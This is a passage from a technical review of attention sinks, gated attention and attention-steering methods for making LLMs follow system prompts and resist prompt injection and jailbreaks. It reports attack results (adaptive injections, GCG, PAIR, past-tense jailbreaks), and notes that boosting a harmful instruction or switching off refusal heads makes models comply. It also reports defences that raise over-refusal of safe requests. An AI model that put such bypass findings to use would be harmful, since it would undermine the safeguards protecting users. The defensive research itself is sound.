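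Qiu and colleagues tried gates on the queries, on the keys, on the values, directly after attention, and after the matrix that combines the heads. The gate directly after attention worked best, lowering the 15-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raising its MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. Adding the same number of parameters in the form of extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95, so the gate's benefit doesn't come only from making the model larger.

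The next table compares some of the gates in the 15-billion-parameter model.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for each coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
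| Constant gate, whatever the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gate that never falls below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

To replace the sink, a gate evidently has to be able to close almost completely and depend on the current token, and each head needs its own. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found much the same in their models, where gates based only on a token's position or its initial vector left the sinks in place. Results with the gate on the values also confirm that sinks don't require massive activations. That gate reduced the largest activation by nearly 90%, but the first token still received almost two thirds as much attention as without it.

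The table also makes it doubtful that removing sinks is the main reason gating improves prediction. The model with shared gates still gave 30% of its attention to the first token, yet it kept about 85% of the improvement in perplexity.

### Effects on training and long inputs

Gating made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, a high learning rate made the ungated version diverge. The gated version trained successfully at that rate and reached a perplexity of 7.08, compared with 7.36 for the ungated version at a lower rate. In the run with 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate removed most of the sudden jumps in loss, but final perplexity improved only from 6.18 to 6.13. In these comparisons, Qiu and colleagues shrank the gated models' feed-forward blocks so that both versions had the same number of parameters.

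They suggest that gating helps because smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in the 16-bit numbers used for training. This is plausible, since an ungated model could also train at a high learning rate when extra normalisation kept large values out of the residual stream.

The results on long inputs are more relevant to why models ignore instructions. Qiu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter models further on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that changes how a model represents positions. After each stage, they tested the models on RULER, a set of tasks that includes finding information in long texts.

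| Input length | No gate, before YaRN | Gate, before YaRN | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before YaRN extended their context windows, the two models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, although only one had strong sinks. This is fairly good evidence that sinks don't make a model ignore text within its training length.

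The large difference after YaRN seems to come more from the changed position encoding than from length alone, because the ungated model also got much worse at lengths it had handled well before. Qiu and colleagues think the change disrupts the learned pattern of attention scores that a sink depends on, and that a gate doesn't depend on such a pattern. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

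### Why does gating help?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the gate helps. It adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one, and it lets a head filter out information irrelevant to the current token. The first explanation has some independent support. Normalising each head's output instead of gating it also adds a nonlinear step, and this lowered perplexity to 5.85, achieving about two thirds of the best gate's improvement.

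Wang divides the benefit of gating differently, into abstention and noise filtering. Abstention means a head can output nothing when it finds nothing relevant, while noise filtering means it can weaken a value vector based on its contents. To separate the two, Wang trained models with 10 to 350 million parameters, using a learned sink term for abstention and a gate on each value vector for filtering.

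| Reduction in loss | 10 million | 50 million | 124 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From adding a sink term | 0.0185 | 0.0068 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 |
| From also adding a value gate | 0.0036 | 0.0065 | 0.0054 | 0.0089 |

Abstention accounted for most of the gain in the smallest models, and Wang concludes that filtering contributed about as much as abstention in the largest. But the standard error of the sink term's gain at 350 million parameters was 0.0084, almost as large as the gain itself, so the direction of the trend is more convincing than the equal split.

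Wang's distinction matters for competing instructions because a value gate can change their relative influence within a head. Suppose instruction A has a weight of 0.665 and a value gate of 0.1, while instruction B has a weight of 0.245 and a value gate of 0.9. The gated weights are about 0.07 and 0.22, so B now counts for about three times as much as A. A sink, a learned sink term or a single gate on the head's output can't change the relative influence of A and B in this way. A model with value gates could therefore learn to suppress or favour a particular kind of instruction, but Wang tested only prediction, not instruction following.

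When many positions attend to the same sink, its value vector gives their outputs a shared component. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined what a gate after attention removes in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They put all coordinates on the same scale and compared the attention output before and after the gate. Patterns closely aligned with the sink kept 74% of their strength after gating, compared with 94.5% for weakly aligned patterns.

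This suggests that the gate weakens sink-related patterns more than others. But without the rescaling, the two kinds kept 4.7% and 4.4% of their strength, so most of the reduction affected both about equally.

A much smaller experiment failed to reproduce the main effect of gating. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained four models with about a million parameters each and found no comparable fall in attention to the first token. Attention to the sink, the largest activations and the bias toward text in certain positions also changed independently of one another. Results from such tiny models are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, but they are a reason not to assume that removing a sink also makes a model use its input more evenly.

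### Dormant heads without a sink

Many heads are still mostly inactive in a model built without a sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares Llama-3.1-8B, which has ordinary attention, with gpt-oss-20b and the gated Qwen3-Next-80B. It measures each head's activity by its average gate value in Qwen3-Next, and by the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink in the other two. In all three models, some heads were consistently active and many others had very low activity. Smaller models trained from scratch with each of the three designs developed the same imbalance.

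If a model ignores a rule because the heads that should read it are dormant, replacing the sink with a gate may not fix the problem. The paper's remedy is to penalise uneven use of the heads during training, which improved the performance of all three designs.

The paper does argue that removing sinks has an advantage. Ordinary models, it argues, have to keep most queries close to the first token's key and push the other keys away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish relevant tokens. In its plots, the queries and keys of gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next are more spread out. This could help a head find a rule in a long input, but the plots can't show that the design causes better retrieval, because they reduce vectors with many dimensions to two and come from models that also differ in size and training data.

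### Which current models use these designs?

Many leading open-weight models have adopted either a learned sink term or a gate. Besides gpt-oss, *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists MiMo-V2-Flash among the models with a learned term. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same formula, with one term per head, and notes that a head's total attention can fall close to zero.

Alibaba has used gates in several generations of Qwen. In the NeurIPS version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next uses their most effective gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* also lists Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as gated. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a gate for every element of the attention output. Inkling 2 Mini, released on November 20, 2026, also has gated attention, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

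Kimi K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, use a form of linear attention in 69 of their 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. In K3.1 Pro, each query in those 24 layers can attend to at most 2,048 selected positions. Unselected tokens get no attention in that layer, so a head there can completely ignore part of a system prompt, which an ordinary softmax head can't.

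Some current models still have attention sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured attention in ten models that take images as well as text. In Gemma 4, the main text sink received 10% to 22% of the attention from the question, and only in the few layers with full attention. In the models that use full attention throughout, the main text sink received 49% to 77%.

### Do these models follow instructions better?

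There appears to be no published test of whether removing sinks makes a model follow instructions better or resist attacks. It would need two models with the same safety training that differ only in their attention design. Qiu and colleagues' dense models would be a good starting point, because the versions with and without a gate are the same size and were trained on the same data. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same conversations, then compare how often they follow a system prompt and how well they resist adaptive attacks.

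*Heads of Security* (2026) covers a related subject but tests a different change. It adds learned adjustments to a trained model's attention scores to protect it from prompt injection. In gpt-oss, it also adjusts the imaginary token's score, because raising only the real tokens' scores would make every head more active. The original sink term stays frozen, so the method can't show how that term affects security.

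OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss provide indirect evidence. The table gives the share of cases in which each model behaved safely or followed the system message. OpenAI's o4-mini is a closed model.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, range over four categories | 97.9–99.3% | 96.0–98.2% | 97.4–99.1% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
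| Not saying "access granted" without permission | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Not saying a forbidden phrase | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
| Not revealing a password | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |

The gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but users could override the models' system messages more easily. The learned sink term in gpt-oss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will prioritize the system message. We can't tell from this comparison whether the term helps or harms, because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI hasn't published o4-mini's attention design. OpenAI leaves the reason for the difference open.

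Some studies described earlier also happened to use models with these designs. In Gamage's test, Qwen 3.5 used forbidden bullet points more often as the conversation went on, which shows that instructions can lose influence even in a gated model.

Gupta and Tembey's results for Qwen3.6-35B, another gated model, suggest that the distraction effect doesn't require a strong attention sink either.

The learned sink term also doesn't provide enough protection against a determined attacker. In one test, 97% of adaptive prompt injections succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, which has this term. There was no matched model without the term, so we can't tell from this result whether it has any effect.

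## Which changes to a finished model's attention make it obey instructions or resist attacks?

Changing a finished model's attention, either while it runs or with a small amount of extra training, takes much less compute than training a model with a different attention design from scratch. If raising the model's attention to a rule makes it follow the rule more often, that is also causal evidence that attention has some effect on obedience. But as with split-softmax, it doesn't prove that lost attention caused the model to ignore the rule in the first place.

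Most of these methods multiply some of a head's attention weights and then rescale them all:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{m_j\,\alpha_j}{\sum_k m_k\,\alpha_k}$$

Multiplying a weight by *m* in this way is the same as adding ln *m* to the token's score before softmax. The methods differ mainly in how they choose *m* and which heads and tokens they apply it to.

### Raising attention to chosen text

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark part of the input for emphasis. In selected heads, it sets *m* to 0.01 for all unmarked tokens and leaves it at 1 for marked ones. If a head gave 2% of its attention to the marked text and 90% to an unmarked sink, it now gives them 67% and 30%. PASTA therefore also activates dormant heads.

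Zhang and colleagues selected the heads by steering each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and keeping those that ranked highly on every task. LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on four tasks rose from 67.3% to 85.9% when the heads were selected using other tasks, and to 95.5% when the selection included the task being tested. Three worked examples in the prompt raised it only to 73.5%.

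When Zhang and colleagues steered all the heads, the model was worse at writing its answer in a required format than it was without steering. They think steering all the heads overemphasises the marked text at the expense of the rest. Steering only selected heads can also have this effect. In GPT-J, PASTA raised the share of answers in the right format from 29% to 92%, but the share that also contained the right information fell from 25% to 19%.

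Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) proposed a gentler method, InstABoost, in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. It adds a constant *B* to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer, so the multiplier *m* is e<sup>B</sup> for those tokens and 1 for the rest. They tried multipliers of up to 20. With a multiplier of 10, an instruction that had 2% of a head's attention gets 17%.

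InstABoost was compared with PASTA and SpotLight. SpotLight raises the instruction's attention weight whenever it falls below a target share. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B followed the instruction.

| Type of instruction | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Seek power or wealth | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
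| Answer correctly | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoid toxic language | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Comply with harmful requests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |

Increasing the model's attention to an instruction helped mainly with style and persona. It didn't make answers more accurate, presumably because the errors came from missing knowledge rather than from ignoring the instruction.

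Too much attention to one instruction can make a model ignore another part of its input. With a high attention target, SpotLight made a model respond in a sad tone without answering the question of how to define art. InstABoost reduced the relevance of answers much less.

In the last row of the table, the boosted instruction told the model to answer even if the answer might be harmful, and the model usually obeyed. Boosting strengthens whatever text it is applied to, so an application that uses it must prevent attackers from choosing that text. The result is weaker evidence about attention, because adding a random vector to the model's internal state made it comply even more often, in 82.5% of cases, so its refusals were evidently easy to disrupt.

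Guardieiro and colleagues also analysed an idealised model in which instructions and other text act as competing if-then rules. If *r* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply at a given step, the boost multiplies the strength that the competing text needs in order to win by about

$$\frac{r\,e^{B}+k}{r+k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and a multiplier of 10, this factor is 1.9. With 999 competing rules, it is 1.009. A constant boost is therefore diluted too, which is a reason to increase the boost with the length of the text, as Xiang did.

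### Changing values instead of weights

Changing attention weights slows a model down. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the full table of weights, and *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) notes that methods that edit this table can't use such software. According to *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), SpotLight roughly doubles the number of softmax operations. That paper's method instead edits the stored keys and values, and adjusts the strength of the edit at each step to protect the quality of the text.

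*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents V-Steer, a method that edits only the stored value vectors. V-Steer runs the model on the prompt and calculates how much the system prompt and a conflicting user instruction each contribute, through each head, to the first word of the answer. In heads where the user instruction contributes more, it enlarges the system prompt's value vectors and shrinks the user instruction's. The attention weights stay the same, so in the edited layer the other tokens' contributions don't change. Attention steering can slow generation by a factor of up to 2.4, while V-Steer adds almost no time after the model has read the prompt.

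In one test, the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, such as to answer in different languages. Llama-3.1-70B followed the system prompt 4.9% of the time. Adding a sentence that said it must always follow this constraint raised the rate to 31.7%, and V-Steer raised it to 92.0%. This is good evidence that the model had processed the system prompt and that the prompt's values still held usable information. V-Steer would help less in a head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink, because enlarging a value with almost no weight adds little to the output.

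### A gate for each head and level of trust

The methods above apply a fixed rule to a head's attention. *Heads of Security* learns a separate rule for every head, to protect models from prompt injection. The application first labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Trusted text normally includes the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own replies, while tool results are untrusted. Each head then adjusts its scores before softmax:

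$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \log \sigma\big(g_{c_i,\,c_j}\big)$$

Here *c<sub>i</sub>* and *c<sub>j</sub>* are the labels of the current token and the earlier one, *g* is a learned number, and *σ* is the sigmoid function. The gate *σ(g)* serves as the multiplier *m*. It lies between 0 and 1, but softmax rescales the weights, so only the differences between gates matter. If a head's gate is lower for trusted text than for untrusted text, the untrusted text gains attention.

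The method trains nine numbers per head, one for each combination of the current token's three possible labels and the earlier token's three. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so this comes to 46,080 numbers, and the model's 70 billion parameters stay unchanged. Each training example pairs a user's instruction with an injected one, and training rewards answering the user's instruction over the injected one.

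The gates can weaken an injected command without directing much more attention to the user's request. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink in the template, 5% to the request and 5% to the command. If the gate is 0.1 for untrusted text and 1 for the rest, the command's share falls to 0.5%, but the request's rises only to 5.2%. Nearly all the attention the command loses goes to the sink.

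### How well the gates resist attacks

*Heads of Security* compares the gates with two other defences. SecAlign fine-tunes a model on the same kind of preference data and changes 349 million parameters in Llama-3.3-70B. ASIDE rotates the vectors of untrusted tokens by 90 degrees before they enter the network, so that the model can distinguish them from trusted ones.

The main test used RL-Hammer, which trains a small language model by reinforcement learning to write injections that work on a particular target. An attack succeeded if the target's first tool call was the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the success rates on 100 new goals. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed OpenAI model.

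| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With gates | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with gates | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

The best attacker succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B 99% of the time with no defence, 82% with SecAlign and 1% with the gates. Injections with fixed wording never worked on GPT-OSS-20B in this test, even with no defence, so only the adaptive attacks could reveal its weakness.

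The rates for the gated models may be underestimates. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B did worse than the one trained against SecAlign, though we would expect it to do better. The directly trained attacker succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. An attacker that started with easier targets and gradually moved to harder ones might do better.

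A second test gave the attacker full access to the model's internals, and an AI system spent 50 rounds improving an attack specifically against the gates. The gates did not prevent this attack, but it needed 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation to succeed on half of the test cases as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

### What the defences cost

Training a model to ignore injected text, as SecAlign does, can make it ignore the user as well. When five worked examples preceded each question, SecAlign lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 56% to 16%, because the model often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. With the gates, accuracy was 55%.

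The same thing happened in conversations. In one, SecAlign's model had been writing about Thai food when the user asked why giving a mouse a cookie is a bad idea. The model replied, "Now, let's get back to cooking," and continued with the recipe. *Heads of Security* suggests that fine-tuning on single exchanges taught the model misleading patterns, and that gates have too few parameters to learn them. More varied training data might also fix the problem.

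ASIDE stopped GPT-OSS-20B from calling tools properly, and it completed at most 10% of tasks on any of the agent tests.

The gates can also make a model complete fewer legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo, they reduced attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed slightly more tasks than before. But on AgentDyn, another test of agents, the share of tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. This may be because some legitimate tasks require an agent to follow instructions in outside material, such as the steps for installing a program, and the gates weaken those instructions too.

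### Why not simply suppress all untrusted text?

On GPT-OSS-20B, *Heads of Security* tested a simpler defence that reduces attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head. The table shows how many tasks the model completed under attack and how often the attacks succeeded. The learned gates in the two tests may come from different training runs.

| Multiplier for untrusted text | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks |
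|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 0.09 in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.04 in every head | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |
| Learned for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 8.9% |

Uniform suppression is a useful causal test because it changes only attention. It confirms that a model obeys injected commands less when it attends to them less. But the model needs to read the tool results to do its work, so strong suppression makes it nearly useless. The learned gates do better because they can suppress the heads that pass on commands while leaving others able to read the results.

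Most of the learned gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but some increase it. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B emails containing injected commands and switched off one group of gates at a time.

| Active gates | Obeyed the injection | Reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.0% |
| Those that reduce attention | 0.31% | 3.6% |
| Those that increase attention | 0.32% | 28.2% |
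| All | 0.37% | 3.1% |

The gates that increase attention seem to help the model detect attacks. With all the gates active, however, the model reports fewer attacks than it did without any defence. A developer who wants an agent to warn its user about injections might prefer a different combination of gates.

In the table, the gates that increased attention to untrusted text reduced obedience about as much as those that decreased that attention, which complicates the idea that attention to an injection leads to obedience. This is weak evidence because the rates were below 1% to begin with, but it suggests that the effect of attention depends on which head is attending.

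The gates also affected the role signal that Ye and colleagues measured. In the gated GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scored injected commands as less like the user's text and identified tool results more easily. This result shows that attention influences role confusion, probably because the model builds later tokens' vectors from information that earlier heads gathered. Role confusion may also influence attention.

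### Someone has to draw the boundary

The application has to label which text is trusted, because the gates can't detect this themselves. Labeling is easy for a web page that a tool has fetched but harder for an email that the user pastes into a message. If the application labels the whole message as trusted, the gates can't separate the email from the user's request. They also can't detect whether the user wanted the agent to follow instructions in a particular document.

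The gates also can't be applied directly to the linear attention used in newer designs, because they adjust the scores between pairs of tokens, which linear attention doesn't compute in the same form. In a model like Kimi K3, where most layers use linear attention, the gates could be applied directly in only about a quarter of the layers.

### Defences that act on the heads behind refusal

A trust boundary doesn't help against most jailbreaks, because the harmful request and the text around it both come from the user. Several defences therefore change the heads that affect refusal, regardless of which text those heads attend to.

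*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a head's whole output by a positive number that depends on the head's query at that position. A number below 1 weakens the head, and a number above 1 strengthens it. A sink scales a head's output in much the same way, but AttentionSwitch learns when to scale it by training on examples of harmful and harmless requests. It selects 20% of the heads, leaves the original model unchanged, and acts only while the model reads the prompt.

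With just 30 training examples, five models rejected an average of 97% of attacks, up from 71%. They still answered 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 99% before. Standard fine-tuning on the same examples raised the rejection rate to 96%, but the models then answered only 25% of ordinary requests.

The multiplier has to depend on the input, like the gates that Qiu and colleagues tested. When Obidov and colleagues used a fixed multiplier for each head, the rejection rate fell from 97% to 83%.

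Obidov and colleagues also tested the defended models against two adaptive attacks, GCG and PAIR. PAIR uses a language model to keep rewriting the request. On average, the models rejected 85% of the attacks with the defence and 59% without it. The improvement varied between models, and DeepSeek-7B still complied with 29% of the adaptive GCG attacks.

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, targeted a jailbreak that puts harmful requests in the past tense. Many models refuse to explain how to make a weapon but will explain how people made it in the past. This jailbreak doesn't depend on distraction, because the request contains no added text that could draw attention away from the harm.

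Park and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks to find the heads involved. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activity of one of these heads could be used to tell past from present tense with 77% accuracy. Switching the heads off reduced attack success only from 42% to 29%. Learning how much to scale each coordinate of their outputs reduced it to 13%. They then fine-tuned the model with this scaling in place and removed the scaling afterward, which left attack success at 8%.

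The model also refused far more safe requests that merely sound harmful. Its refusal rate on a difficult set of these rose from 29% to 67%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 71%. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model refusing anything suspicious more often. In Obidov and colleagues' adaptive tests, models with ASGuard rejected 66% of attacks, only 7 percentage points more than undefended models. However, they had trained ASGuard on 30 general examples rather than on the past-tense attack it was designed for.

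### Spreading refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, an attacker needs to affect only those. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by how much each wrote along the refusal direction. When the researchers switched off the top 50 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, the model began to answer harmful requests in detail.

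To fix this, Huang and colleagues switch off a random half of the heads in every layer while training the model to refuse harmful requests, and leave all the heads on for harmless ones. The model can't rely on any particular head, so it has to learn to refuse with many different combinations of heads. After this training, they had to switch off many more heads to produce the same amount of harmful output.

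The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after training, under three attacks.

| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% → 1% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

Training hardly changed how often the models refused safe requests, but that rate was already high, at 63% in Llama-3-8B. The third attack is called "Adaptive" because it uses the target model's own probabilities to search for a prompt. But Huang and colleagues ran the published code for all three attacks and did not redesign them to defeat the new training. The table also compares the trained models with the originals, which had not been trained on the extra refusal examples. Comparing them with a model fine-tuned on the same examples with all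 its heads switched on would show how much of the improvement comes from spreading refusal over more heads.

### The interventions compared

The table below lists the main changes to finished models described so far. Most of them change how much one piece of text or one head contributes. Only the last three were designed around sinks or massive activations, and the protection from *Surgery* may not depend on sinks. None was designed to correct saturation, and attention sharpening pushes heads towards saturation.

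| Intervention | What it changes | Problem it targets | Best evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax | Total weight on the system prompt | Dilution | Overall, matched or beat repeating the prompt | Lower MMLU accuracy |
| Xiang's boost | Scores of the prompt's tokens | Dilution | Answers fully in French rose from 31% to 94% in a small model | More discussion of the instruction itself |
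| PASTA | Weights on unmarked text, in selected heads | Low attention to marked text | Average accuracy rose from 67% to 95% in LLaMA-7B | Search for heads; can neglect other text |
| InstABoost | Scores of the instruction, in all heads | Low attention to the instruction | Emotion tasks rose from 69% to 88% | Also strengthens harmful instructions |
| V-Steer | Value vectors of conflicting instructions | Small contribution of the system prompt | Obedience rose from 5% to 92% in Llama-3.1-70B | Both instructions must be marked |
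| Attention sharpening | Scores of the whole prompt | Attention drawn from the harmful request | Adaptive GCG success fell from 42% to 23% | Worse answers to harmless requests |
| Suffix suppression | Largest 1% of weights from template tokens to the user's message | Dominance of the attacker's suffix | Success fell from 60% to 9–24% | Not tested on adaptive attacks |
| *Heads of Security* | Scores by level of trust, in each head | Attention to injected commands | Best adaptive attack fell from 97% to 10%, and from 99% to 1% | Needs trust labels; fewer AgentDyn tasks completed |
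| AttentionSwitch | Output size of 20% of heads | Heads that weaken refusal | Rejection of adaptive attacks rose from 59% to 85% | Slightly more refusals of safe requests |
| ASGuard | Selected heads, then the model's parameters | Past-tense jailbreak | Success fell from 42% to 8% in Llama-3.1-8B | Many more refusals of safe requests |
| Dropping heads in training | Which heads the model uses to refuse | Refusal concentrated in a few heads | Harmful answers fell from 71–100% to 0–21% under AutoDAN-HGA | Extra training; small losses on some tests |
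| Yona and colleagues' repair | Neurons that turn repeated words into sinks | Sinks and massive activations | Less drift in examples from LLaMA 1 | Benchmark changes of −1.8 to +1.0 points |
| *Surgery* | Attention to sinks during fine-tuning | Loss of refusals | Unsafe answers fell from 28% to 9% in Llama 3 8B | Needs paired harmful answers and refusals |
| Weakening the first token's vector | Largest coordinates before each later attention block | Massive activations | Score on safe requests rose from 66 to 74 in Qwen3-4B | Severe damage at full strength |
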